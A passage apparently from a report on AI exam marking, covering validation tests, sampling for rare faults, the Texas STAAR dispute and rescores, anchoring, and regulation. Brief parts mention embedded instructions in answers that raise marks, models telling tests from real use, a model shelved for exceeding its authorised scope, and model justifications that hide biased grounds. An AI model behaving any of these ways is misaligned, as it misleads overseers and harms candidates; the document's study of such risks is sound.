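In the eighth test, a shadow run, the new system marks a live exam alongside the existing one, but the board does not use its marks. The board then repeats the earlier comparisons on the full set of scripts. Where the system and the examiner differ widely, another examiner reads the script without seeing either mark. The system should pass only if it meets all the earlier limits and somebody can explain every cluster of large differences. The shadow run is the best chance of finding problems that nobody thought to include in the samples, such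 as an unusual keyboard or a popular but unexpected answer.

Joanna Williamson notes that having a person and a system mark in parallel has another advantage, because the machine's mark cannot influence an examiner who has not seen it. But the board still pays for a full round of human marking, so it saves nothing that year. Testing is expensive even without parallel marking. Williamson quotes ETS researchers who tested GPT-4 as a marker for a writing test and called the validation work "time consuming and costly". They found the evidence too weak to justify reporting GPT-4's scores unless they were combined with scores from an established engine or human markers.

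Trying a system on practice exams is a cheaper step. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, describe generative marking on an Australian study website with more than 5,700 registered students. The developers can see how often people override the system's marks. The override rate may reveal obviously wrong marks, but it misses any wrong mark that a student or tutor accepts. Xu and colleagues designed the system for exam preparation, not final results.

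### Which tests find which faults

The table matches some typical faults with the tests most likely to reveal them.

| Fault | Test most likely to find it | Test that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key in the wrong order | Known answers | Repeated marking, since the mark is wrong in the same way every time |
| Correct answers with accents get 0 | Known answers that include accents | Comparison with examiners, if few scripts contain accents |
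| The system is too harsh on everyone | Comparison with examiners | Repeated marking |
| The system is too harsh on one group | Comparison by group | Comparison with examiners, if the errors cancel out |
| The mark depends on chance | Repeated marking | A single comparison with examiners |
| Padding raises the mark | Changes that should not alter the mark | Comparison with examiners, if few candidates padded their answers |
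| An embedded instruction raises the mark | Adversarial answers | A shadow run, if no candidate tried it |
| The system loses answers when it is busy | Exam-day load | Known answers sent on a quiet day |
| One essay in 500 gets a wrong score | Shadow run | Any test with a few hundred scripts |
| A server fault begins after testing | None | All eight |

### Faults that affect few candidates

If a fault gives a wrong mark to a share p of scripts, and a board checks n scripts at random, then

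chance of seeing at least one wrong mark = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the Massachusetts fault, about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores, so the share affected, p, was about 0.19 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such essay, a test needs n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 1,600 scripts. The table compares this case with the share of IELTS tests that had wrong marks and with a rarer, hypothetical fault.

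| Share of scripts affected | Wrong marks among 100,000 scripts | Chance of seeing one in 300 scripts | Scripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (IELTS) | 1,200 | 97% | 250 |
| 0.19% (Massachusetts) | 190 | 43% | 1,600 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3% | 30,000 |

By the same formula, a board that checks 500 scripts and finds no wrong marks can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault rate is below about 0.6 per cent. In an exam with 100,000 candidates, a fault rate that low could still mean about 600 wrong results.

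These figures are optimistic because they hold only if checkers notice every wrong mark. A score of 0 for a good essay is easy to spot, but an error of one mark looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. If checkers notice only half of the wrong marks, the number of scripts needed at the Massachusetts rate rises to about 3,200, or to about 16,000 if they notice one in ten.

Faults are also mixed in with ordinary disagreements. If the system and the examiner differ by two marks or more on 5 per cent of the scripts that the system handled correctly, a sample of 1,600 will contain about 80 such differences, and the fault will add about three. Somebody has to read all 83 and notice that three have a different cause.

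The calculation also assumes that the fault occurs at random and that the board chose its scripts at random. But a fault might affect every script from 0.19 per cent of schools, perhaps because they use the same old model of tablet. A board that took 100 scripts from each of 16 schools would then have only a 3 per cent chance of including an affected school, even though it still had 1,600 scripts. Taking one script from each of 1,600 schools would restore the chance to 95 per cent.

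A sample, however large, cannot reveal a fault that depends on something the sample lacks. A million English answers without accented letters would not show how the software treats "región". For this kind of fault, a few well-chosen answers are better than thousands of random ones, and one accented answer may be enough if the software makes the mistake every time. But somebody has to think of accents first, so a board needs both invented answers and a large random sample.

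### Changes after the tests

Test results apply to one version of a system. Joanna Williamson quotes researchers who say that models may be "changed without warning or notice". Gayed describes a study by Pack and colleagues that tested four language models twice and found that their scores correlated less closely with human scores the second time.

New questions cause a similar difficulty. In an earlier study, Gayed's model had a kappa of 0.83 on essays about the two questions its training had covered. In the later study, it had a kappa of 0.70 on eight new questions. Some of the drop may come from how he compared the scores, since the later study used only three broad bands. Accuracy was fairly even across the eight questions, which is encouraging. But all eight asked for the same sort of opinion essay, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do on a question that asks candidates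 to compare two poems.

English exam boards rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand, so they can seldom test a system on the questions it will mark. Joanna Williamson cites a proposal by Schneider and colleagues for people to mark some answers to the new questions in every exam, so that the board can check the system's marks against theirs. An exam with 20 questions and 200 double-marked answers to each would need 8,000 human marks before the system could start. Schneider and colleagues admit that the need for such marking is a "major hurdle".

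Candidates may also write differently once they know that a machine will mark their work. According to the Ofqual paper, Williamson and colleagues thought this very likely, and thought that researchers had largely ignored it. A board's sample may not show the change, because its scripts come from candidates who were writing for a human reader. A shadow run may not show it either, because candidates have little reason to adapt their writing to a system whose marks do not count. Their new habits may appear only after a year or two, when teachers have seen which answers get high marks.

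The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of research on advanced AI, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could make their behaviour in a test a poor guide to how they behave outside it.

### What developers test before a release

Companies that build general-purpose models test them before release. The tests mostly cover general skills such as mathematics and programming, the help a model might give malicious users, and how it behaves when it carries out tasks by itself.

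Such tests can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In April 2025, by contrast, the company released the flattering version of ChatGPT despite its own testers' doubts.

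An exam board therefore learns little about marking from these tests. A model that misbehaves when it operates other software could fail one of them and still mark well, since marking may only require it to read an answer and return a number. Even if a model passes them all, the board does not know whether the model can tell a good history essay from an excellent one, or whether it treats second-language writers fairly.

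Some information from the developer would still be useful. The ETS guidance that Joanna Williamson summarises calls for a report on the text used to train the model and for the developer's results on established measures of fairness. These could help the board decide which groups and kinds of answer to test most thoroughly.

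## Human checks, appeals and rules once the system is in use

Software that passes every test before an exam can still go wrong once it is in use, because the provider may change the model or a server may develop a fault. People therefore have to keep checking marks while the exam is running, and candidates need a way to challenge wrong marks that those checks miss.

### Ways of combining people and machines

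Joanna Williamson's paper for Ofqual sets out the trade-offs of several arrangements. The table applies four of them to an invented exam with 100,000 scripts. The assumed rates are one in ten for scripts that people check, one in four for scripts that the software flags and people take over, and one in ten for double-marked scripts that need a further reading.

| Arrangement | Human readings | Main strength | Main weakness |
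|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks, people check a random sample | 10,000 | Shows how often the software is wrong | Leaves most wrong marks in place |
| Software marks, people mark the flagged answers | 25,000 | Sends people the answers the software finds hardest | Misses mistakes the software is sure about |
| A person and the software mark separately | 110,000 | Neither mark influences the other | Saves no human marking |
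| Software marks, a person reviews every mark | 100,000 | Somebody sees every script | Reviewers may simply accept the mark |

Of the two cheaper arrangements, checking a random tenth of the scripts lets the board estimate how common wrong marks are, while checking the flagged quarter can correct more of them. Suppose 2,000 of the scripts have wrong marks. A random tenth contains about 200 of them, so the other 1,800 candidates keep their wrong marks, but the board learns that about 2 per cent of its results are wrong. If the flagged quarter contains 1,400 of the wrong marks, examiners can correct those, but nobody reads the unflagged scripts, so the board never finds out about the other 600. The board needs both checks, and it has to draw the random sample from all the scripts, including the unflagged ones.

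Williamson warns that flagging can also be unfair because a person and a program apply slightly different criteria unless the question has a definite answer, so two candidates in the same exam may face different standards. A board would have to monitor whether the program flags the answers that need checking and whether it flags some groups of candidates more often than others.

Separate marking can also check the examiners. If one examiner's marks keep differing from the software's, the board can send that examiner for more training. Researchers at the University of Cambridge favour using AI as a "second pair of eyes" in this way and sending large differences to another person. That person has to know the mistakes that examiners and the software typically make.

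Boards can also divide the work by criterion, for example by having the software mark spelling while an examiner marks the argument. A candidate may then get credit twice for one strength, or lose marks twice for one weakness.

### The pull of a mark already seen

Even when someone reviews every mark, they see the existing mark before judging the work themselves, which can influence their own judgement. This effect is called anchoring.

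*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece on whether this pull depends on who gave the mark. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list of which of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too generous. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the rest that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave a mark.

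| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark if a "colleague" gave the 5 | Average distance if "AI" gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

With the harsh mark, the AI label left teachers further from the fair mark. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the effect at 0.30 marks, or 22 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.50. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. With the generous mark, they found no significant effect of the label, but the plausible range was wide enough to include one as large as with the harsh mark.

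Jim Dickinson concludes in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that the deference "runs in the direction that hurts students", which fairly describes the label's effect. But teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the 5 was too generous, whichever label they saw, so reviewers of AI marks might still leave more undeserved marks in place than they take away.

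The experiment cannot measure the full effect of anchoring, because every teacher saw a mark. A group that saw none would have shown how far teachers' own marks fall from 8 or 2. The teachers also had nothing at stake, and real marking has no list of right answers. Goulas and colleagues expect subtler errors to be harder to catch, but acknowledge that uncertainty could also make examiners think more independently.

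Anchoring can also be hard for the exam board to detect. Suppose the board sends an essay to a senior examiner when the software's mark and the examiner's differ by three or more. The software gives an essay 10 out of 20, and an examiner working alone would give it 14. If the examiner sees the 10 and moves only halfway towards 14, the final mark is 12. The candidate loses two marks, and the recorded difference is too small for the essay to be sent for review. In the board's records, the examiner and the software appear to agree well. When examiners mark without seeing the software's mark, the records show the full difference of four.

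Full review may not save money. Williamson lists it as having "no efficiency gain", and Dickinson points out that it saves money only if the reviewer does not really redo the thinking.

### The ten per cent check in Massachusetts

Massachusetts uses a sample check, in which people also mark 10 per cent of the essays marked by its trained scoring engine. If the state chose these at random in 2025, the 75,000 essays in the sample would have included about 140 of the 1,400 with wrong scores. The number would rarely fall below 115 or rise above 165 by chance, so the sample almost certainly included some of the wrongly scored essays.

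Even so, a teacher in Lowell reportedly raised the alarm. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* quotes the state as saying it learned of the problem during the "discrepancy period", when school districts can see preliminary results and report anything odd. It does not explain how the state chose the tenth of essays that people also marked, when they marked them, or what happened when the two scores differed.

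Several explanations are possible. The state may have looked only at overall agreement. If each of the 140 essays lost three points, the average score in the sample would have fallen by less than 0.006 of a point, too little to notice. The sample may have come from batches that the fault did not affect. Or someone may have seen a few large differences and corrected those essays one by one without asking what caused the differences.

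A Lowell school official suggested a larger sample, which would help if the tenth that was checked contained no examples of the fault. If it already contained 140, the state would have done better to examine every large difference in scores. One teacher would have raised an essay's score from 0 to 6 out of 7, and an error that large could be seen without statistics. The teacher also knew how well the pupil could write, which a marker in a scoring centre would not.

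### Texas and its school districts

A group of Texas school districts sued in 2024 because they questioned whether results in the state's STAAR tests were valid now that an automated system marked them (The Texas Tribune, 2024). The state uses these results to rate every school from A to F, and it must close a school or replace the district's board after five failing ratings in a row.

Texas redesigned STAAR in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written answers, and it brought in a scoring engine to avoid hiring people to mark them all. According to The Texas Tribune, the engine was trained on 3,000 answers that people had marked twice. It marks every written answer first, and people then re-mark about a quarter. That quarter includes a random sample, answers the engine scored with low confidence, and answers it does not recognise, such as those with a lot of slang or some Spanish.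 People mark tests taken entirely in Spanish.

Zeros became more common when the engine was first used, in December 2023. The Texas Education Agency gave two reasons. Most pupils who sit the December tests are retaking them after a low score, so they differ from the usual candidates. The mark scheme had also changed. A year earlier, only a blank answer got a zero, but the new scheme also allowed a zero for an answer without coherent structure or evidence.

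The superintendent of the Lewisville district also saw a "drastic increase" in zeros. Retakes cannot explain it, because pupils there on a different timetable take the tests for the first time in December. The new mark scheme or a fault in the engine could explain it. Having people mark the answers that scored zero by the new scheme, without seeing the engine's score, would have distinguished between these explanations.

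### The court's decision

Five districts brought the second lawsuit, and 28 more joined on the morning of the hearing in September 2024. The trial judge blocked the release of that year's school ratings. On 3 July 2025 the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed the order and dismissed the claims against the state's education commissioner (*Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*, 2025).

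The court first gave the reasons for automating the marking. The 2024 tests produced about 15.8 million written answers, and state law requires results within 21 days. Marking them all by hand would have cost an estimated $15 to $20 million more.

Two members of the expert committee that advises Texas on its tests gave evidence for the state. Andrew Ho of Harvard testified that the engine predicts human scores better than a second human marker would. He attributed the lower results to a real decline in achievement. James Pellegrino, a former professor of psychology and education, said he knew of no evidence that the scoring was invalid. Both were well qualified, but state law requires their committee to judge whether the tests are valid, so they were partly defending the committee's own decision.

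The districts offered no expert in testing. Their witnesses were school administrators who described results they could not explain, such as an eight-point drop in fifth-grade science. The court replied that those pupils had been in first grade when the pandemic closed schools, and that some strange results are bound to turn up among three million tests. That reply accounts well for isolated oddities but less well for a pattern that repeats across schools, although the districts would have needed a statistician to show one.

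Some witnesses pointed to scores that rose when people re-marked the tests. The court held that this showed only that the engine and a person had disagreed, not which was right. That is correct about essays in general, but Texas built its engine to give the score a person would have given, so a different human score counts against it, even if another person might have agreed with the engine.

Texas law protects state officials from lawsuits unless they exceed their powers, and no law required people to mark the tests. The court found that the districts could not proceed because they had produced no competent evidence on scoring. It did not find that the engine was accurate. One of the three judges would have let the districts seek more documents from the state, but the majority refused because the request could have involved millions of scores.

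### Rescores in Dallas and Arlington

Four weeks after the ruling, the Dallas school district reported that it had sent 5,420 tests for rescoring by people and that 35 per cent had received higher scores, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). In 2024 it had sent more than 4,600 answers, and about 43 per cent of them gained points. "One time may be an outlier. I consider two times a pattern," said the superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde. She wanted changes to the system but did not call for its abolition.

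At Thomas Jefferson High School, scores rose on 22 of the 59 rescored tests, and seven pupils moved from failing English to passing it. One of them could stay on the basketball team instead of taking a remedial class.

In Arlington, near Dallas, the rescores also changed schools' ratings. The district submitted 4,370 rescoring requests in June 2025. In late July the state told it that a problem on the state's side would keep the new scores out of that summer's ratings, according to the Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal*. The district appealed, and on 9 December the state wrote that several Arlington schools had "received inaccurate A-F ratings", Arlington ISD (2025) reported. Six schools moved up a letter grade, including Berry Elementary, which went from F to D. Another 38 improved by less than a letter grade, according to CBS News' *Dozens of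 Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

The gains could matter more for individual pupils. Arlington ISD counted 935 pupils with higher scores, of whom 616 reached a higher performance level. The higher scores enabled 39 pupils to meet the graduation criteria. The district later reported that it had sent in 3,268 answers the following year and that 22 per cent came back with higher scores.

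### Why the rescores do not give an error rate

The Dallas figure could arise without any fault, as an invented example shows, so it does not prove that the engine gets a third of its scores wrong.

Suppose two equally careful people mark the same 100 essays. They agree on 60, and the second person scores 20 higher and 20 lower. Texas never lowers a score after a rescore, so if the second person were the rescorer, the state would record 20 increases and 80 unchanged scores. A fifth of the scores would rise only because people disagree about essays.

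Districts also choose which tests to send. If teachers recognise half of the 80 essays whose scores would not rise and hold them back, they submit 60 and get 20 increases, a rate of 33 per cent, which is close to the figure for Dallas.

The statewide numbers are consistent with a very wide range of error rates. By late July 2025 Texas had received rescore requests for about 21,600 of more than three million reading tests, and nearly 6,200 of those scores had gone up. The share of all scores that were too low could be anywhere from 0.2 per cent, if rescoring would have raised no others, to 28 per cent, or more than 800,000 tests, if it would have raised scores at the same rate everywhere. Both extremes are implausible, and more requests from worried districts would not narrow the range much.

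Comparisons among the rescored tests are the strongest sign in the dispute that something went wrong. In Dallas, scores rose on 85 per cent of about 450 rescored third-grade tests, and nearly 40 per cent gained at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across Texas, scores rose on about 70 per cent of rescored third-grade tests. Ordinary disagreement between careful markers rarely reaches four points out of ten. Districts' choice of tests also cannot explain why third grade was so different, unless they chose differently in that grade. They may have been more selective with the youngest pupils, for instance by sending only zeros.

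The state told one district that it had received rescoring requests for human-marked answers as well as machine-marked ones. According to Blaze Media's figures for 2026, people made 42 per cent of the recorded errors. They mark only about a quarter of the answers, so they appear to make more errors per answer than the engine. This comparison is unreliable too, because the engine passes its hardest answers to people and districts may have looked for particular kinds of test.

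A fair measurement would start with a random sample of answers marked by the engine and another of answers marked by people. Examiners would mark both again without knowing the earlier scores or whether the engine or a person had given them, and the state would count decreases as well as increases. Texas already sends people a random sample of the engine's work. Results from that sample, reported separately for each grade, would be much better evidence than the appeals. The Austin Chronicle reports that David DeMatthews of the University of Texas is concerned about the rescores but does not think them decisive either. He worries more that people will stop checking the engine over time.

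### Who can afford to appeal

A rescore in Texas costs 50 dollars unless the score goes up. At Dallas's success rate of 35 per cent, a request costs 32.50 dollars on average, or about 93 dollars per higher score. A large district can treat this as a predictable expense, but a family that sends in one test pays either nothing or the full 50 dollars. The principal of Thomas Jefferson, where most pupils come from low-income families, doubted that parents would risk it.

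The chance of a correction therefore depends on the school district. Dallas is one of about 1,200 districts in Texas, but it made roughly a quarter of the requests in July 2025. Its 5,420 requests would have cost about $176,000 after refunds, and Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that the fee led Dallas to limit its requests. A pupil with the same wrong score in a district that did not want to pay the fee would probably have kept that score.

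Texas handled another kind of answer more fairly in September 2026, when it reviewed short typed answers, which the scoring engine does not mark, and gave about 27,200 pupils extra credit. The review covered more than 1.6 million exams, and the state updated the school ratings without waiting for appeals, according to The Texas Tribune. Nobody had to suspect a mistake or pay a fee. Essays take far longer to read, so the state could not review every essay, but it could re-mark all the zeros in a grade where rescoring had raised marks unusually often.

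### Reasons written by a model

A candidate deciding whether to appeal needs to know why the answer lost marks. Generative marking seems well suited to explaining this, because the model can write a justification for every mark at almost no cost.

A model's justification for a mark may not describe how it reached that mark. Williamson quotes Naismith and colleagues, who studied marking by GPT-4 and warned that its reasons may be "rationalizations for decisions actually grounded in biasing features". For example, a model could mark an essay down for non-native phrasing, then write that the argument lacked depth. The candidate would spend the appeal defending the argument and never learn that the phrasing had lowered the mark.

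Methods that try to explain a model from the outside have a similar weakness. Many use a second model to explain what the first one did, and that explanation can be wrong. Williamson also cites Lottridge and colleagues, who found that measures of how much each word influenced a mark could not yet explain the marks satisfactorily.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold machines to an unfair standard, because human decisions are about as opaque as a neural network's. Maclure replies that this compares a machine with a lone human mind, whereas people make important decisions inside institutions designed to catch individual mistakes. This is true of examiners, who go through standardisation, work under a senior examiner and can defend a mark to colleagues who know the same mark scheme. But the exam board provides those safeguards and could build comparable ones around software.

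A candidate can still use a written justification by checking its claims against the answer. A claim that the answer never mentions evaporation, for example, is wrong if the answer does mention it, however the model arrived at the mark. A comment such as "the analysis could be deeper" is too vague to check. In either case, someone who has not seen the model's mark or reasons should re-mark the answer, because a persuasive paragraph may anchor their judgement even more than a number does.

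In British universities, AI marking could also allow appeals that the law now rules out. The body that handles student complaints in England and Wales cannot consider questions of academic judgement, such as whether an essay deserved 62 or 68. Dickinson argues that this protection assumes that an expert read the work and formed a view. Whether anyone did so is a question of fact, which the complaints body can examine. In one case, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The complaints body thought it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than an AI detector's result. A marker who had only approved a model's suggestion would find it harder to give such an account.

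### When one fault calls for a wider re-mark

A successful appeal corrects one mark, but the same fault may have affected thousands of other candidates who did not appeal. Williamson asks whether a board that finds one inappropriate mark, and cannot explain it, must have people re-mark every answer.

If the board knows the cause, it can usually find the candidates affected. Massachusetts had the affected essays rescored and rechecked the spread of scores in random batches, and IELTS corrected results after two software faults were identified. Texas has a rule that if its engine's scores stop matching human scores closely enough, the state pauses the marking, reprograms the engine and has all the affected answers rescored. This protects pupils against faults large enough to show up in the comparison, but a rare fault could leave overall agreement almost unchanged.

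When the cause of marking errors is unknown, a board can have examiners re-mark a random sample, plus extra scripts from candidates who used the same type of device or took the exam on the same day. Re-marking everything at once is rarely the best next step, because it would take weeks and examiners would introduce random errors of their own. If serious errors cluster in one group, the board can re-mark that group. If they appear everywhere and nobody can explain them, the results are not safe to use and a full re-mark is fair, however expensive.

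A partial re-mark also creates an inequality, since some candidates have a mark from a person and others a mark from software. Boards make this worse if they only allow marks to rise. In the earlier example of two careful markers, 20 of 100 candidates would gain from a second reading and nobody would lose, although the first marks were as good as the second. Letting marks only rise is understandable when a state rates schools or a pupil wants to graduate, but when candidates compete for a fixed number of places, each undeserved gain pushes out someone else.

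### Rules in England, the EU and the United States

In England, an exam board cannot let AI alone determine a candidate's mark. Ofqual's rules require human judgement in marking, and the regulator cites the risks of bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency. Its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI was not ready to mark alone because it still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*.

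Ofqual supports other uses, particularly quality checks. For example, software could look for unexpected patterns in an examiner's marks, and a senior examiner could then read the scripts. Ofqual has not yet decided how much human involvement is enough when software produces the marks. A statistician who monitors the averages is involved but may never read an answer. The Greek experiment suggests that requiring a person to approve each mark would also achieve less than it seems to.

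The European Union's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they mark exams, decide admissions or detect cheating during tests. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Under the Act, those people should be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, so they do not yet protect candidates. The Act can exempt software from the high-risk category if it only checks whether a teacher's grades depart from the teacher's usual pattern, which resembles the use that Ofqual encourages.

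American states make their own arrangements, which may not be laws. New Jersey planned to have AI mark most of the writing in its new state tests in spring 2026. Government Technology reports that the contractor, Cambium, assumed that 25 per cent of the answers would go to trained people, including those the software flagged as "unusual" or "borderline". The software is a scoring engine, not generative AI, and was trained on human scores from practice tests that pupils took the previous autumn.

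Although the plan alarmed teachers, it may have involved more human marking than the year before, when software alone scored about 90 per cent of the essays in New Jersey's tests. The quarter to be marked by people is a planning assumption in a company's proposal, and the actual share will depend on how many answers the software flags.

Steve Beatty, president of the state's largest teachers' union, wants a person to check the writing of every pupil who fails. This would protect pupils from being wrongly failed, one of the most harmful errors, without requiring them to pay a fee or appeal. It would miss pupils who wrongly passed and other scoring errors among those who passed, so the state would still need to check a random sample.

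### What strict rules give up

Requiring people to mark everything also has disadvantages for candidates. With its software, New Zealand released results 3.5 weeks sooner, which gives candidates who failed more time to prepare for a resit. Texas judged that it could not afford to mark so many written answers without automation. A state in that position might go back to multiple choice, and its pupils would then get less practice in writing.

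Human marking is also inconsistent, and candidates seldom find out. Estonia sends an essay to a third examiner when the first two disagree widely, but many exams have only one marker. A candidate who gets a harsh examiner may lose a university place as a result. Williamson accepts that software could reduce this random error and some forms of bias, although a board would have to show that it did so in the exam concerned. Under a rule that bans marking by AI alone, candidates' marks still depend on which examiner they get, even where the board has good evidence that software would do better.

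The savings can also be smaller than expected. The Austin Chronicle reports that Texas hired almost 10,000 fewer people to mark its tests in 2024 than the year before and saved a net 9.8 million dollars, well below the original estimate. Williamson worries about what happens to expertise when such work disappears. Teachers who mark exams take what they learn back to their classrooms, and a board would need them if its software failed during the marking season.

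Using software to check examiners keeps their expertise and could still catch a harsh marker before the results come out, but the results would not come out any sooner.
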